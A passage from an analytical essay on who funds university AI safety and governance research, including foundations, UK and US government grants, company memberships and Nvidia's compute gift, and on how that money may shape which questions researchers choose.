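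These links could bias donors in either direction. Critics feared that licences for advanced AI would protect established companies from competitors, but the foundation replied that such rules would mostly burden large companies. A long pause in AI development could greatly reduce the value of the donors' investments. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, hold much of their wealth in AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says a further $40 billion a year in funding depends on two stock market listings, of which Anthropic's has since taken place. AI safety research may therefore lose much of its income if AI companies fail.

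In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a student publication, made a related accusation. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-ordered AI slowdown (Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*). This allegation concerns campaigning, and whether it is true does not settle whether donors changed what professors think or study.

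### The donors' defence

One answer is that foundations find people who already hold these views. FHI was more than ten years old when Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016. Edwards expected students in a 2018 class on human extinction to worry about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but found some of them more concerned about AI destroying humanity. This shows that donors didn't invent the worry, but it is weaker evidence about who made it grow. FHI became much larger with Open Philanthropy as its main funder. Some students also came across the idea through effective altruism clubs, so their interest was not independent of the movement.

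Foundation staff also say that hardly anyone else would pay. Mike Levine, a spokesperson, told the Post that the risks "were not garnering sufficient attention from others", partly because people saw them as speculative. He compared them with the risk of pandemics before the coronavirus. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's two chief executives, had written that there was little money or status in the subject in 2016, so the foundation set out to build a supply of young people to work on it. This is a good justification for the grants, but it strengthens the critics' factual claim, because the foundation's choices had more effect on the field if nobody else was paying.

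Grantees' publications are the best evidence for the defence. Narayanan received $863,143 and is one of the best-known critics of the foundation's view of AI. Liang received almost $5.8 million in three grants and signed the 2024 statement that asked for strong evidence before costly regulation. Krueger, who also received a grant, co-wrote the main criticism of that statement. Edwards told the Post that climate change was a bigger threat than rogue AI. CSET says it chooses its research and recommendations with complete independence, and its spokesperson pointed to staff who emphasise present harms.

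Some of the foundation's grantees clearly reach their own conclusions. But these are established academics who could find other money, so their independence shows little about how free a researcher would be if their only salary came from the grant. Donors may also influence researchers' questions more than their answers. Narayanan's grant paid for a test of whether AI can do AI research, the question that most worries people who expect superintelligence soon. A sceptic might find that AI does badly on the test, but would still be studying the foundation's question.

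### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Both sides mostly argue from individual cases. Some comparisons would do more to separate the two accounts.

| What to check | If donors created the interest | If donors backed existing interest |
|---|---|---|
| Work published before a first grant | Little about extreme risk | Similar questions, on less money |
| Applicants who only just missed a grant | Most chose another subject | Most continued, perhaps more slowly |
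| Groups that lost money when FTX collapsed | They moved to whatever paid | They looked for new donors for the same work |
| Academics with no such grants, after ChatGPT | Interest grew much less than among grantees | Interest grew about as fast |

Applicants who narrowly missed funding would be the most useful comparison, because they resemble the successful ones in most ways except the money. But a postdoctoral researcher who stopped working on the subject after a rejection might have cared deeply about it and needed to pay the rent. Researchers would therefore have to count applicants' papers and also ask them about their beliefs, both before the decision and a few years later.

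Testing whether funding puts pressure on researchers' conclusions is harder. Someone could judge each group's findings without knowing who funded it, then check whether groups with results unwelcome to their funder were less likely to have their grants renewed. There are too few large university grants for this test, but Longterm Wiki lists more than 2,600 grants by Coefficient Giving on all subjects, and those for AI research might be enough. The foundation would still have to disclose which renewal requests it had turned down and give researchers access to its rejected applications.

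## Money from governments and companies

Researchers who would rather not depend on one foundation can apply to governments or companies. Since 2023 the United States and Britain have offered universities grants for work on AI safety. All three programmes in the table had closed to new applicants by August 2026.

| Programme | Budget | Awards | Size of each award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20 million | 11 in the first year | About $1 million on average |
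| Systemic AI safety grants (UK) | £8.5 million | 20 | Up to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project (led by the UK) | £27 million | 60 | £50,000 to £1 million |

The American programme came first. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities, published the call in February 2023 with two deadlines, according to its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, gave the NSF $5 million for the programme. The NSF asked researchers to state safety guarantees precisely and support them with experiments or mathematical proof, according to HigherGov's copy of the call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). An engineer could meet this standard by proving that a delivery drone will never fly within ten metres of a person. The programme had little to offer governance researchers, because a question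 such as who should pay when the drone crashes cannot be answered with such a guarantee.

Eleven projects shared $10.9 million in the programme's first year, according to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab. The last application deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF now lists the programme as archived. President Trump returned to office a year after that deadline, so his administration's priorities can't explain why applications closed, though they may affect whether there is a successor.

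Britain's first programme was broader. It funded research on "systemic" safety, which means protecting the hospitals, markets and public services that use AI, as well as improving the models. The UK government announced the money in 2024 in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. In *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the AI Security Institute suggested subjects such as misinformation, critical infrastructure and changes in the labour market.

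More than 300 teams applied for grants from the AI Security Institute. External reviewers shortlisted 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. That is a success rate below 7%, compared with about 19% for Britain's main public research funder. At 7%, a researcher would write about 14 applications on average to win one grant, and these grants lasted only a year.

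Judging by their titles, about five of the 20 projects are mainly about institutions, work or policy. One at Nottingham is designing ways to investigate and learn from AI incidents, and another at Queen Mary University of London studies how workplaces can deal with the risks. About eight are mainly technical, including one at Imperial College on keeping data confidential while a model processes it. The other seven mix the two or are hard to classify. No title mentions human extinction or biological weapons.

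Even 20 grants of the maximum size would have cost only £4 million, less than half the announced budget. Cambridge's data science centre had told applicants to expect larger awards in later rounds (C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*), but the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists only the closed first round.

### From safety to security

In early 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Its American counterpart also dropped "Safety", becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The next British programme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, concentrated on problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. It would consider other topics, but research on AI and jobs fitted it less obviously than it had fitted the systemic programme. The institute's new name may reflect a change of priorities already under way.

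The Alignment Project followed in July 2025 with an initial budget of £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. A government-led programme could therefore match the dominant foundation's spending on this fairly narrow kind of research.

Governance researchers could apply to the Alignment Project if their work fitted its priorities. When the institute announced the 60 winners, it named mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science as fields, but not law or political science.

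In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second funding round that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A centre that had planned to fund a post from the second round would have needed another source of money.

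Britain was still spending on AI security. In October 2026 the government assigned £415 million to four security programmes, including £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, 2026). The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, was still accepting applications for its Safeguarded AI programme, which relies heavily on mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended (ARIA, *Funded projects*). Money was less clearly available for studying who should control AI than for this technical work.

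Public grants also do little to fix short contracts. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends projects of 6 to 24 months, or only 4 to 6 months when the institute itself pays. The grants can support doctoral students during a project but not for a whole four-year doctorate. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, so a university has to cover salaries first. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the funding agreement ends. Oxford's four-year foundation grant is much better suited to training people.

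### How a broad question became a grant

The call for the Alignment Project started with two questions that are far too broad for a two-year budget. Both appear in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to prevent AI systems from doing things that threaten collective security, even if they try to. The second is how to design systems that don't try to.

The institute therefore broke them into smaller questions for each discipline. The AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* describes alignment as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it but may have different aims. Economists have long used this model for employers and workers. Here the principal is a person and the agent is an AI system. The institute wanted to know which safety arrangements would still work if the AI could do things nobody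 had anticipated.

One of the suggested problems starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. If an employer doesn't know everything a worker might do, the contract with the best guaranteed outcome pays the worker a fixed share of the income.

Suppose a shop owner gives the manager half of what the shop earns. The owner knows of one way to run the shop, which earns £100 and takes £25 worth of the manager's effort. The manager gets £50 and is £25 better off. The manager would switch to a method the owner hasn't thought of only if it also left the manager at least £25 better off on average. The manager's half would then have to average at least £25, so the shop would earn at least £50 on average and the owner would keep at least £25 of it.

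This guarantee no longer holds if the manager can do serious damage. Suppose the manager finds a gamble that takes no effort and has an equal chance of earning £200 or losing £1,000. The owner bears all the losses. The manager expects to make £50 and takes the gamble, while the owner expects to lose £450. An AI system might have options like this. The institute asked economists to find the best arrangement when reducing the chance of harm also makes the system less useful.

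An economist can study that problem with familiar tools and submit the results to an economics journal, which reduces the career risk of working on AI.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 short applications and invited 101 teams to develop full ones, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. A research sponsor from the institute helped each of these teams improve its plan, its budget and its explanation of how the work would make AI safer. Proposals had to pass tests of relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to do the work. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions.

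One of the 60 grants went to Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues. They are studying how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences, and whether designers could influence that behaviour by making the system forget some of what it learns. Their question differs from the problem about hidden actions, so they took the general area from the call but chose the question themselves.

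The call had already cited two of Bergemann and Morris's publications as useful starting points. Leading experts often do well in a competition based on their field's literature, and they may well deserve to. But a call written this way is less likely to attract a question that none of the cited experts has thought of.

### Company money in a public programme

OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed, as did the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, an Australian government department and several philanthropies. The programme can therefore fund more research than the British government would have funded alone, but some of the money comes from companies whose products the research concerns.

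The institute's rules from August 2025 allow some funders to score applications by additional methods. Terms for publishing results are settled case by case, because funders may have different expectations. The rules do not specify which funders this applies to. An academic applying to what looks like a government programme could also have to meet a company's criteria.

The arrangement has advantages over a direct gift because the institute runs the competition, asks assessors to consider conflicts of interest and publishes the list of winners. But it can't remove every overlap in roles in a small field. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the programme's advisory board, as does a scientist from Google DeepMind.

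Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with more than $10 million from the companies and philanthropic partners for independent research on frontier models.

### What a company gets for $300,000 a year

The Stanford Center for AI Safety, part of the university's engineering school, sells memberships to companies. Its *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for prospective members, describes three levels.

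| Membership | Price per year | Research themes | Some of the other benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $50,000 | None | Events and logo display |
| Associate | $150,000 | 1 | Access to students for recruitment |
| Strategic | $300,000 | 2 | Support for a named scholar or research project |

The brochure promises members "direct influence on research direction" and says strategic members help professors define major projects about their company's most pressing safety problems. A carmaker might ask for better ways to test whether a self-driving system recognises cyclists at night. That research would be valuable, but the carmaker is unlikely to pay for a study of whether cities should allow such cars at all.

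Researchers at the center have to share results from member funding with the public, and they release any software as open source. A member can ask for extra money to go to a particular subject or professor, but the program director decides on the allocation. These safeguards make it hard for a company to keep bad results secret. They do much less to limit companies' influence over which questions researchers study, and the center offers to sell that influence in its brochure.

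In early 2026 the center's listed members and sponsors included Accenture, Ford, IBM, Siemens and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, but none of the leading frontier AI developers. It also listed the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which, like the companies, had an interest in its research.

Stanford's larger AI institute, HAI, has a similar programme. In 2024–25 HAI secured $22 million for research and other collaborations through its industry programmes, and funded more than 50 new projects through company memberships. The projects covered applied subjects such as finance, insurance, marketing and user interface design. One paper from these projects was about statistical arbitrage, a way to profit from small differences in prices, and another was about how decentralised organisations can govern their own use of AI.

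Company money seems to have brought HAI more work on business uses of AI, but there is little sign that it brought more work on catastrophe. An insurer that pays for research, for example, will probably want it to cover insurance. Donors who worry about extinction similarly draw research towards that risk, so a centre with both kinds of donor could have few people studying topics that interest neither.

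The overall effect is hard to measure from HAI's accounts, which don't separate companies' gifts from those of individuals and foundations. HAI's income in the 2025 financial year was $36.2 million, of which 83.5% was "gifts and other income" and about 4% was sponsored research.

### Nvidia's offer

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British AI safety researchers $250 million of computing power, or $50 million a year for five years. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in Imperial College's student newspaper, lists Imperial and a laboratory founded by Imperial, Oxford and University College London among the beneficiaries. Researchers will get the computing power through Nvidia's partner companies in Britain. Imperial had not said which of its projects or departments would benefit.

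The offer is worth about seven times the whole Alignment Project. It probably costs Nvidia less than giving $250 million in cash would, because the company makes the chips and its partners may have spare capacity. Computing power is useful for training models and testing AI agents, but a university can't use it to pay a lawyer's salary or send a political scientist to interview regulators. A university that accepts the offer may therefore do more technical research without anyone deciding that technical research matters more.

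Nvidia's support also creates a conflict of interest, because some academic proposals for governing AI through chips would restrict its products. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative works on this subject, and the University of Oxford is now one of the founders of a laboratory that Nvidia will help. The initiative and the laboratory are separate, and Nvidia isn't publicly known to have asked anyone to avoid the subject. But a university would have reason to be nervous if one of its centres proposed strict limits on a major donor's products.

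A university could reduce the danger by having a committee outside the benefiting departments approve such gifts and publish the terms. It could also refuse any condition that lets the donor choose projects or withdraw computing power because of a result. Five years is long enough for researchers to become dependent on a gift, so guaranteeing it for the full period would protect them better than renewing it each year.

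### Research that needs a company's consent

Even a well-funded academic may need a company's permission to study its model.

| Research question | What the researcher needs | Who can refuse | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a released model give dangerous advice? | An account, and permission to test the safeguards | The developer | An open-weight model |
| What can a model do before its release? | Early access | The developer | Results from a government institute |
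| Does a model hide what it knows? | Access to its internal workings | The developer | An open-weight model |
| Does a new training method make large models safer? | Thousands of chips | A cloud company or donor | A smaller experiment |

Researchers who use substitutes often study a slightly different question. An open-weight model may be several months behind the best closed ones, and a safety method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

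Governments also rely on companies for access to models. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this arrangement has come under threat. A university centre has less to offer a developer than a government does, so it is in an even weaker position if the developer refuses access.

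A developer can influence research without paying for it by choosing who gets early access to its models. Suppose two academics ask for access to a new model. One has published a paper praising the company's safeguards, and the other has published one showing how to defeat them. Both papers may be accurate, but if the company admits only the first academic, the next round of evidence will come from the one who praised its safeguards. The company might have a legitimate security reason for its choice, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it did.

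### Whether company money changes findings

The best-known evidence on company funding comes from medicine. Systematic reviews have found that drug trials sponsored by manufacturers tend to reach more favourable conclusions about the drugs than other trials do. Companies may publish good results more readily or compare their drug with a weak alternative. They may also sponsor trials of drugs that are likely to work, which involves no bias in the research.

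Medicine is an imperfect guide to AI governance. Many trials test the same drug on similar patients, so reviewers can compare sponsored and independent results. Papers on AI policy rarely test the same claim, and academics who accept company money may already have held different views from those who don't. It is hard to tell, for example, whether having co-authors at Meta and Hugging Face affected Kapoor and colleagues' conclusions about open-weight models.

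As with foundation grants, a fairer test would compare funded academics with similar unfunded ones, looking at the questions they study as well as their conclusions. A company might fund honest research on whether its safeguards can withstand attacks but never on whether it should have released the model. Comparing only conclusions would not reveal this omission.

### Why universities take the money

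Without outside help, most university researchers can't run experiments on the largest models, and their results go out of date. The Alignment Project offers more computing power than academics can usually get, and Nvidia's gift could do the same on a larger scale. A centre that refused all such help would avoid one conflict of interest, but it might learn little about current systems.

AI companies can also make research cheaper for people who receive no grants. Chesterman and Loy note that free or inexpensive AI tools could give researchers at poorer universities analytical help that only elite laboratories used to have. But many of these tools run on models that companies own and host, so these researchers come to depend on the companies' prices and terms.

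A centre can accept a company's chips and still be the counterweight to private interests that Chesterman and Loy want if it chooses its own research questions, publishes whatever it finds and could keep operating without the chips. The last condition is the hardest to meet for a centre whose staff are on short contracts.

Governments could make this research easier by requiring developers to give qualified researchers access to their models. Academics would then no longer need a company's goodwill to examine its products, although someone would still have to pay for the computing power.

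## Which questions the centres took up, and why

Donors, companies and tenure committees can influence which questions researchers choose. Comparing the centres' recent work with two published lists of questions, one from before ChatGPT's release and one from after, gives some idea of which ones they took up.

### Two agendas, six years apart

Dafoe's 2018 agenda divides AI governance into three parts. The first covers what AI might become able to do and how soon, the second how companies, governments and the public will compete over it, and the third what institutions people would build if they could cooperate. Dafoe compared these to finding out what steel costs, dealing with rival developers and residents, and drawing the master plan when building a city. The third part was the least developed. The agenda concentrates on extreme risks because Dafoe wrote it for scholars, officials and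 philanthropists who already put such risks first, many of them effective altruists.

One passage describes four possible international bodies. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also check compliance and authorise countries to punish violations. A third could enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would develop advanced AI and hold a monopoly on it.

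*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) has a much narrower scope. Its 33 authors include researchers at Stanford, Oxford, MIT, Cambridge and Berkeley. The paper groups technical problems by task (assessment, access, verification, security, turning goals into requirements, and monitoring the whole industry) and divides the first four tasks by what they apply to (data, computing power, models, or systems in use). For example, one problem in verifying computing power is how an outsider could confirm where a chip is and what it is computing.

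An earlier version of that problem appears in the 2018 agenda, where Dafoe asked how far outsiders could observe whether an AI system was safe. Countries would need to know this to check an agreement without intrusive inspections. Reuel and colleagues broke the question into problems engineers could work on. According to its *Publications*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a paper in April 2026 on verifiable chip manufacturing and another that month on fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves an AI computing cluster. Neither paper can show whether the United States or China would agree to be checked.

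Reuel and colleagues say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. They also warn that a tool for monitoring chips could let a government spy on legitimate users. They deliberately left out political questions, so the contrast between the two agendas doesn't prove that researchers lost interest in politics. The centres' later work is better evidence of whether they did.

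### What the centres have worked on

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has covered more of these questions than any other centre described so far. With the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, its researchers surveyed views on risk thresholds, because it was still unclear which ones would be appropriate (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). It also held a meeting on how companies sort risks into tiers in incompatible ways, which makes the risks hard to compare or add up (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). The initiative's *International AI Governance* lists work on harmonising rules for civilian AI, and continuing work on how to verify international agreements and share AI's benefits.

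The table compares the two agendas with work since 2023. The last column gives only clear examples, so a centre's absence doesn't prove that nobody there has studied the question.

| Question | 2018 agenda | 2024 agenda | Examples since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | As a measure of progress | Yes | Oxford (safeguards), Stanford (hacking), Princeton (reliability), Harvard (agency) |
| Risk thresholds | No heading | No heading | Oxford (survey), Stanford (criticism of computing thresholds) |
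| Standards | Yes | Turning goals into requirements | Oxford (EU code of practice), Harvard (identifying AI agents) |
| Computing power | As an input to AI | Yes | Oxford (verification), Cambridge (controls on chips), MIT (costs and trends) |
| International institutions | Yes | No heading | Oxford (AI summits), Cambridge (a joint laboratory) |
| Liability | No heading | No heading | Harvard (AI agents), Stanford (open-weight models) |
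| Concentration of power | Yes | No heading | Harvard (public control of AGI), MIT (expert ranking), Oxford (unequal access to agents) |
| Models kept for internal use | As a hypothetical case | No heading | Oxford (open problems), MIT (registration) |
| Limits on development | Yes | Enforcing limits on computing | Harvard (whether to build AGI), Cambridge (slowing AI through chips), Princeton (the case against restriction) |

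Model testing has attracted the widest range of centres. It suits computer scientists, and both companies and governments want the results. The centres have done less on AI companies' internal use of their own models, and some of the early work came from outside universities. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, described its *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) as the first report of its kind on the subject. Ziosi and colleagues at Oxford listed internal use among their open problems a year later.

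Neither agenda has a heading on liability, but Harvard's centre, which is in a law school, took up the question of who should pay for harm caused by AI. Dafoe called the dangers of AI "negative externalities", meaning harms to people other than those who cause them. An economist would introduce liability in the same way, but Dafoe's agenda went on to discuss races and treaties.

Four other universities contribute. At Berkeley, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity produced *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which helps fill the gap both agendas left on thresholds. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology runs an observatory that counts AI research by subject and country. The economic model of a race to AGI came from the University of Chicago's public policy school and a co-author at Vanderbilt. At Toronto, the computer scientist David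 Duvenaud co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could gradually lose influence over economies, culture and governments without a sudden AI takeover.

### Counting papers

Nobody has published a full count of each centre's output by question, but there are counts for the wider field. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. Silva counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, and work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, as ethics. One model screened every title and abstract, and another reread the 8,374 candidates and removed papers in which safety or ethics was a side issue. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

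*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post, used a similar method on three of the same conferences and extended the count into 2026.

| Year | Safety papers at ten conferences | Safety papers at three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
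| 2026 | – | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS |

Ethics papers also increased, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but safety overtook them that year.

Very little of this work was about governance. Silva classified 28 safety papers under technical governance and policy, and 183 ethics papers under governance and law. Together they make up 0.3% of all papers published at the ten conferences. The LessWrong count includes 26 papers on policy and governance among 2,328 on safety. Neither count covers law reviews, economics journals or centres' own reports, so governance research as a whole is certainly larger. But a computer scientist who reads only the main conferences will see very little of it.

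Research on the catastrophes that motivate much of the field was also scarce. Silva found only 28 papers on dangerous-capability tests, biological risk, deceptive AI, and control of untrustworthy AI combined. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability, attacks on models to find weaknesses, or alignment training. The counts for these small categories are unreliable, though. The LessWrong count included 55 papers on dangerous-capability tests, compared with Silva's 11, and the extra year may not explain all of the difference.

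Silva mainly argues that AI safety neglects harm to Black people. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions usually class work on social bias as ethics. But Silva also checked the papers' own wording, regardless of category. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety problem.

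A second language model agreed with Silva's first screening 98% of the time. In the samples used for checking, one of the study's authors sided with the original label in 96 of the 131 cases where the two models disagreed. The overall trend is therefore more reliable than the label on any one paper.

The definition also affects how large the boom looks. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted papers on "responsible AI", a broader category, and found a 29% increase, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024, while the safety papers in Silva's count more than tripled. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, in *AI safety*, looked well beyond these conferences and found 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with an author in the United States, and 6,772 with one in China. The American articles were 21% of the total, which implies about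 56,000 worldwide.

Companies have more influence on this research than their number of papers suggests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. It found that companies dominated safety and reliability research even more than generative AI research as a whole, measured by total citations.

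### Two groups that rarely cite each other

Safety and ethics researchers often appear at the same conferences but rarely discuss each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety, including preprints, and found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

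Most of the remaining papers mentioned it only in passing. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously the paper dealt with the other field's arguments and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers did neither to any great extent. Only 59 did both, and another 32 discussed the other field mainly to reject its approach. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do that.

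Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores against their own. Agreement was modest at first. It became substantial only after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements, which probably made the scores look more reliable than they were. Still, the basic finding doesn't depend on small differences in scoring.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers also tend to collaborate within their own fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of co-authorships stayed within one community. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. But about half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so their interests overlap more than their collaborations do.

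Weak governance is one of the concerns that AI ethics and AI safety researchers share. Ethics researchers tend to ask who is accountable when a system does harm, while safety researchers tend to ask how to keep it reliable throughout its life. A regulator needs answers to both questions, for example when an AI agent wrongly cancels someone's insurance.

### Better AI

Safety research may have grown simply because AI became more capable. The timing fits this explanation, since centres as different as Stanford's HAI and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center turned towards frontier models after ChatGPT's release, and safety's share of conference papers more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

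Researchers sometimes cite events as their reason for changing priorities. More than 100 people, including some at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard and Berkeley, contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers included Casper and Mindermann (2026). It made society's resilience to AI failures a main research area for the first time, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Narayanan and Kapoor at Princeton had already argued for resilience, starting from a much less alarming view of AI.

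The Singapore statement also calls for ways to check AI development inside companies, now that developers use AI to oversee other AI. Such use of AI was still largely hypothetical in 2018, when Dafoe asked readers to imagine a laboratory that expected to achieve superhuman abilities within two years, possibly including the ability to do AI research.

Seven of the nine questions in the table appear in some form in Dafoe's agenda, which came out before GPT-2, so recent progress can't have suggested them. That progress probably brought more people to questions that a few specialists were already asking, and made some of those questions practical enough to test. It doesn't explain why researchers at Oxford and Princeton looked at the same models and chose different questions.

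### Money

Foundations probably did not pay for most of the growth, since most new safety papers had no identified link to them or to the organisations they support. In the LessWrong count, a paper had a link if its authors' affiliations or its acknowledgements matched a list of safety organisations and funders. In 2019, five of nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 available papers did.

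Open Philanthropy was the most common philanthropic funder, credited in 120 papers, about 5% of the total. Some funding links will be missing from the list, and researchers with no grant may have joined a field that grants had helped to make respectable. Even so, foundations probably didn't pay directly for most of the growth at these conferences. The count is much weaker evidence about governance research, which made up only 26 of the papers and depends more heavily on grants at several of the centres.

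Another test is whether work on a topic began before the grant for it. Reuel and colleagues published their agenda in July 2024, eight months before Open Philanthropy's grant for Oxford's programme in technical AI governance. Robert Trager of the Oxford initiative co-wrote the agenda, so the grant didn't create Oxford's interest in the subject. But the funder had been supporting this circle of researchers for years. GovAI, Dafoe's group, thanked Open Philanthropy in its 2018 annual report, and Ben Bucknall, one of the agenda's two lead authors, worked on it at GovAI after the group had left Oxford.

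Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute published their model of an AI race in 2013, three years before Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority, so that foundation's money can't have been the reason they took up the question.

Open Philanthropy's grantees at Oxford, Stanford and Princeton disagree about how dangerous AI is and what evidence regulation needs. Their shared funder therefore can't explain their positions, though it may have influenced which questions they chose.

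The influence of company money is also hard to isolate. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares citations of papers by funder, but a difference could mean either that the money helped or that companies picked researchers who were already successful.

### Careers and training

The conference counts are what one would expect if careers rewarded technical work. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, and that there were 761 papers on interpretability alone.

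The same numbers would appear, however, if political scientists and lawyers were writing plenty about AI but submitting it elsewhere. A better test would compare researchers in one discipline before and after tenure. If rewards were holding them back, they should move to less conventional questions once they had tenure.

The Chicago paper is a small piece of evidence that tenure has a limited effect on which questions researchers choose, perhaps because their training may continue to shape those questions long after the career pressure has gone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, one of its authors, is a dean with a named professorship and hardly needs a safe topic. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that the work began with market structure and whether there should be one firm or many. That is a conventional starting point for an economic model, and it led to a conventional kind of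 paper, though the subject was unconventional.

### People who brought their questions with them

Some continuity comes from a small group of people. Trager and Ben Garfinkel both commented on Dafoe's 2018 agenda and co-wrote the 2024 one. A centre that hires from this group will probably take up its questions too.

Stephen Casper kept working on mostly the same subject after moving from MIT to Harvard. At MIT, Casper co-wrote the 2024 agenda and the paper on the pitfalls of evidence-based policy, and at Harvard was a lead writer of the Singapore statement, which covers many of the same problems. Harvard's work on AI safeguards grew when it appointed someone who already studied them. The Belfer Center still had to decide to hire such a person, and improvements in AI may have influenced that decision.

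The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has also hired people with no such history, such as its postdoctoral specialist in random graphs. This suggests it wasn't looking only for people with settled opinions about AI risk, who would have been easier to find. It seems to have hired the specialist for a skill, and the specialist took up AI risk as part of the job.

No study isolates why any centre chose its questions. At Oxford, better models, a large grant, recognised engineering doctorates and recruits from Dafoe's old group all arrived within about two years, so researchers can't use the timing to separate their effects. They could learn more by following academics who change universities but keep the same funder, and others who lose a funder but stay where they are. If the first group changed topics more often, the university would seem to matter more than the funder. But some of that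 group may have moved because they already wanted to study something else.
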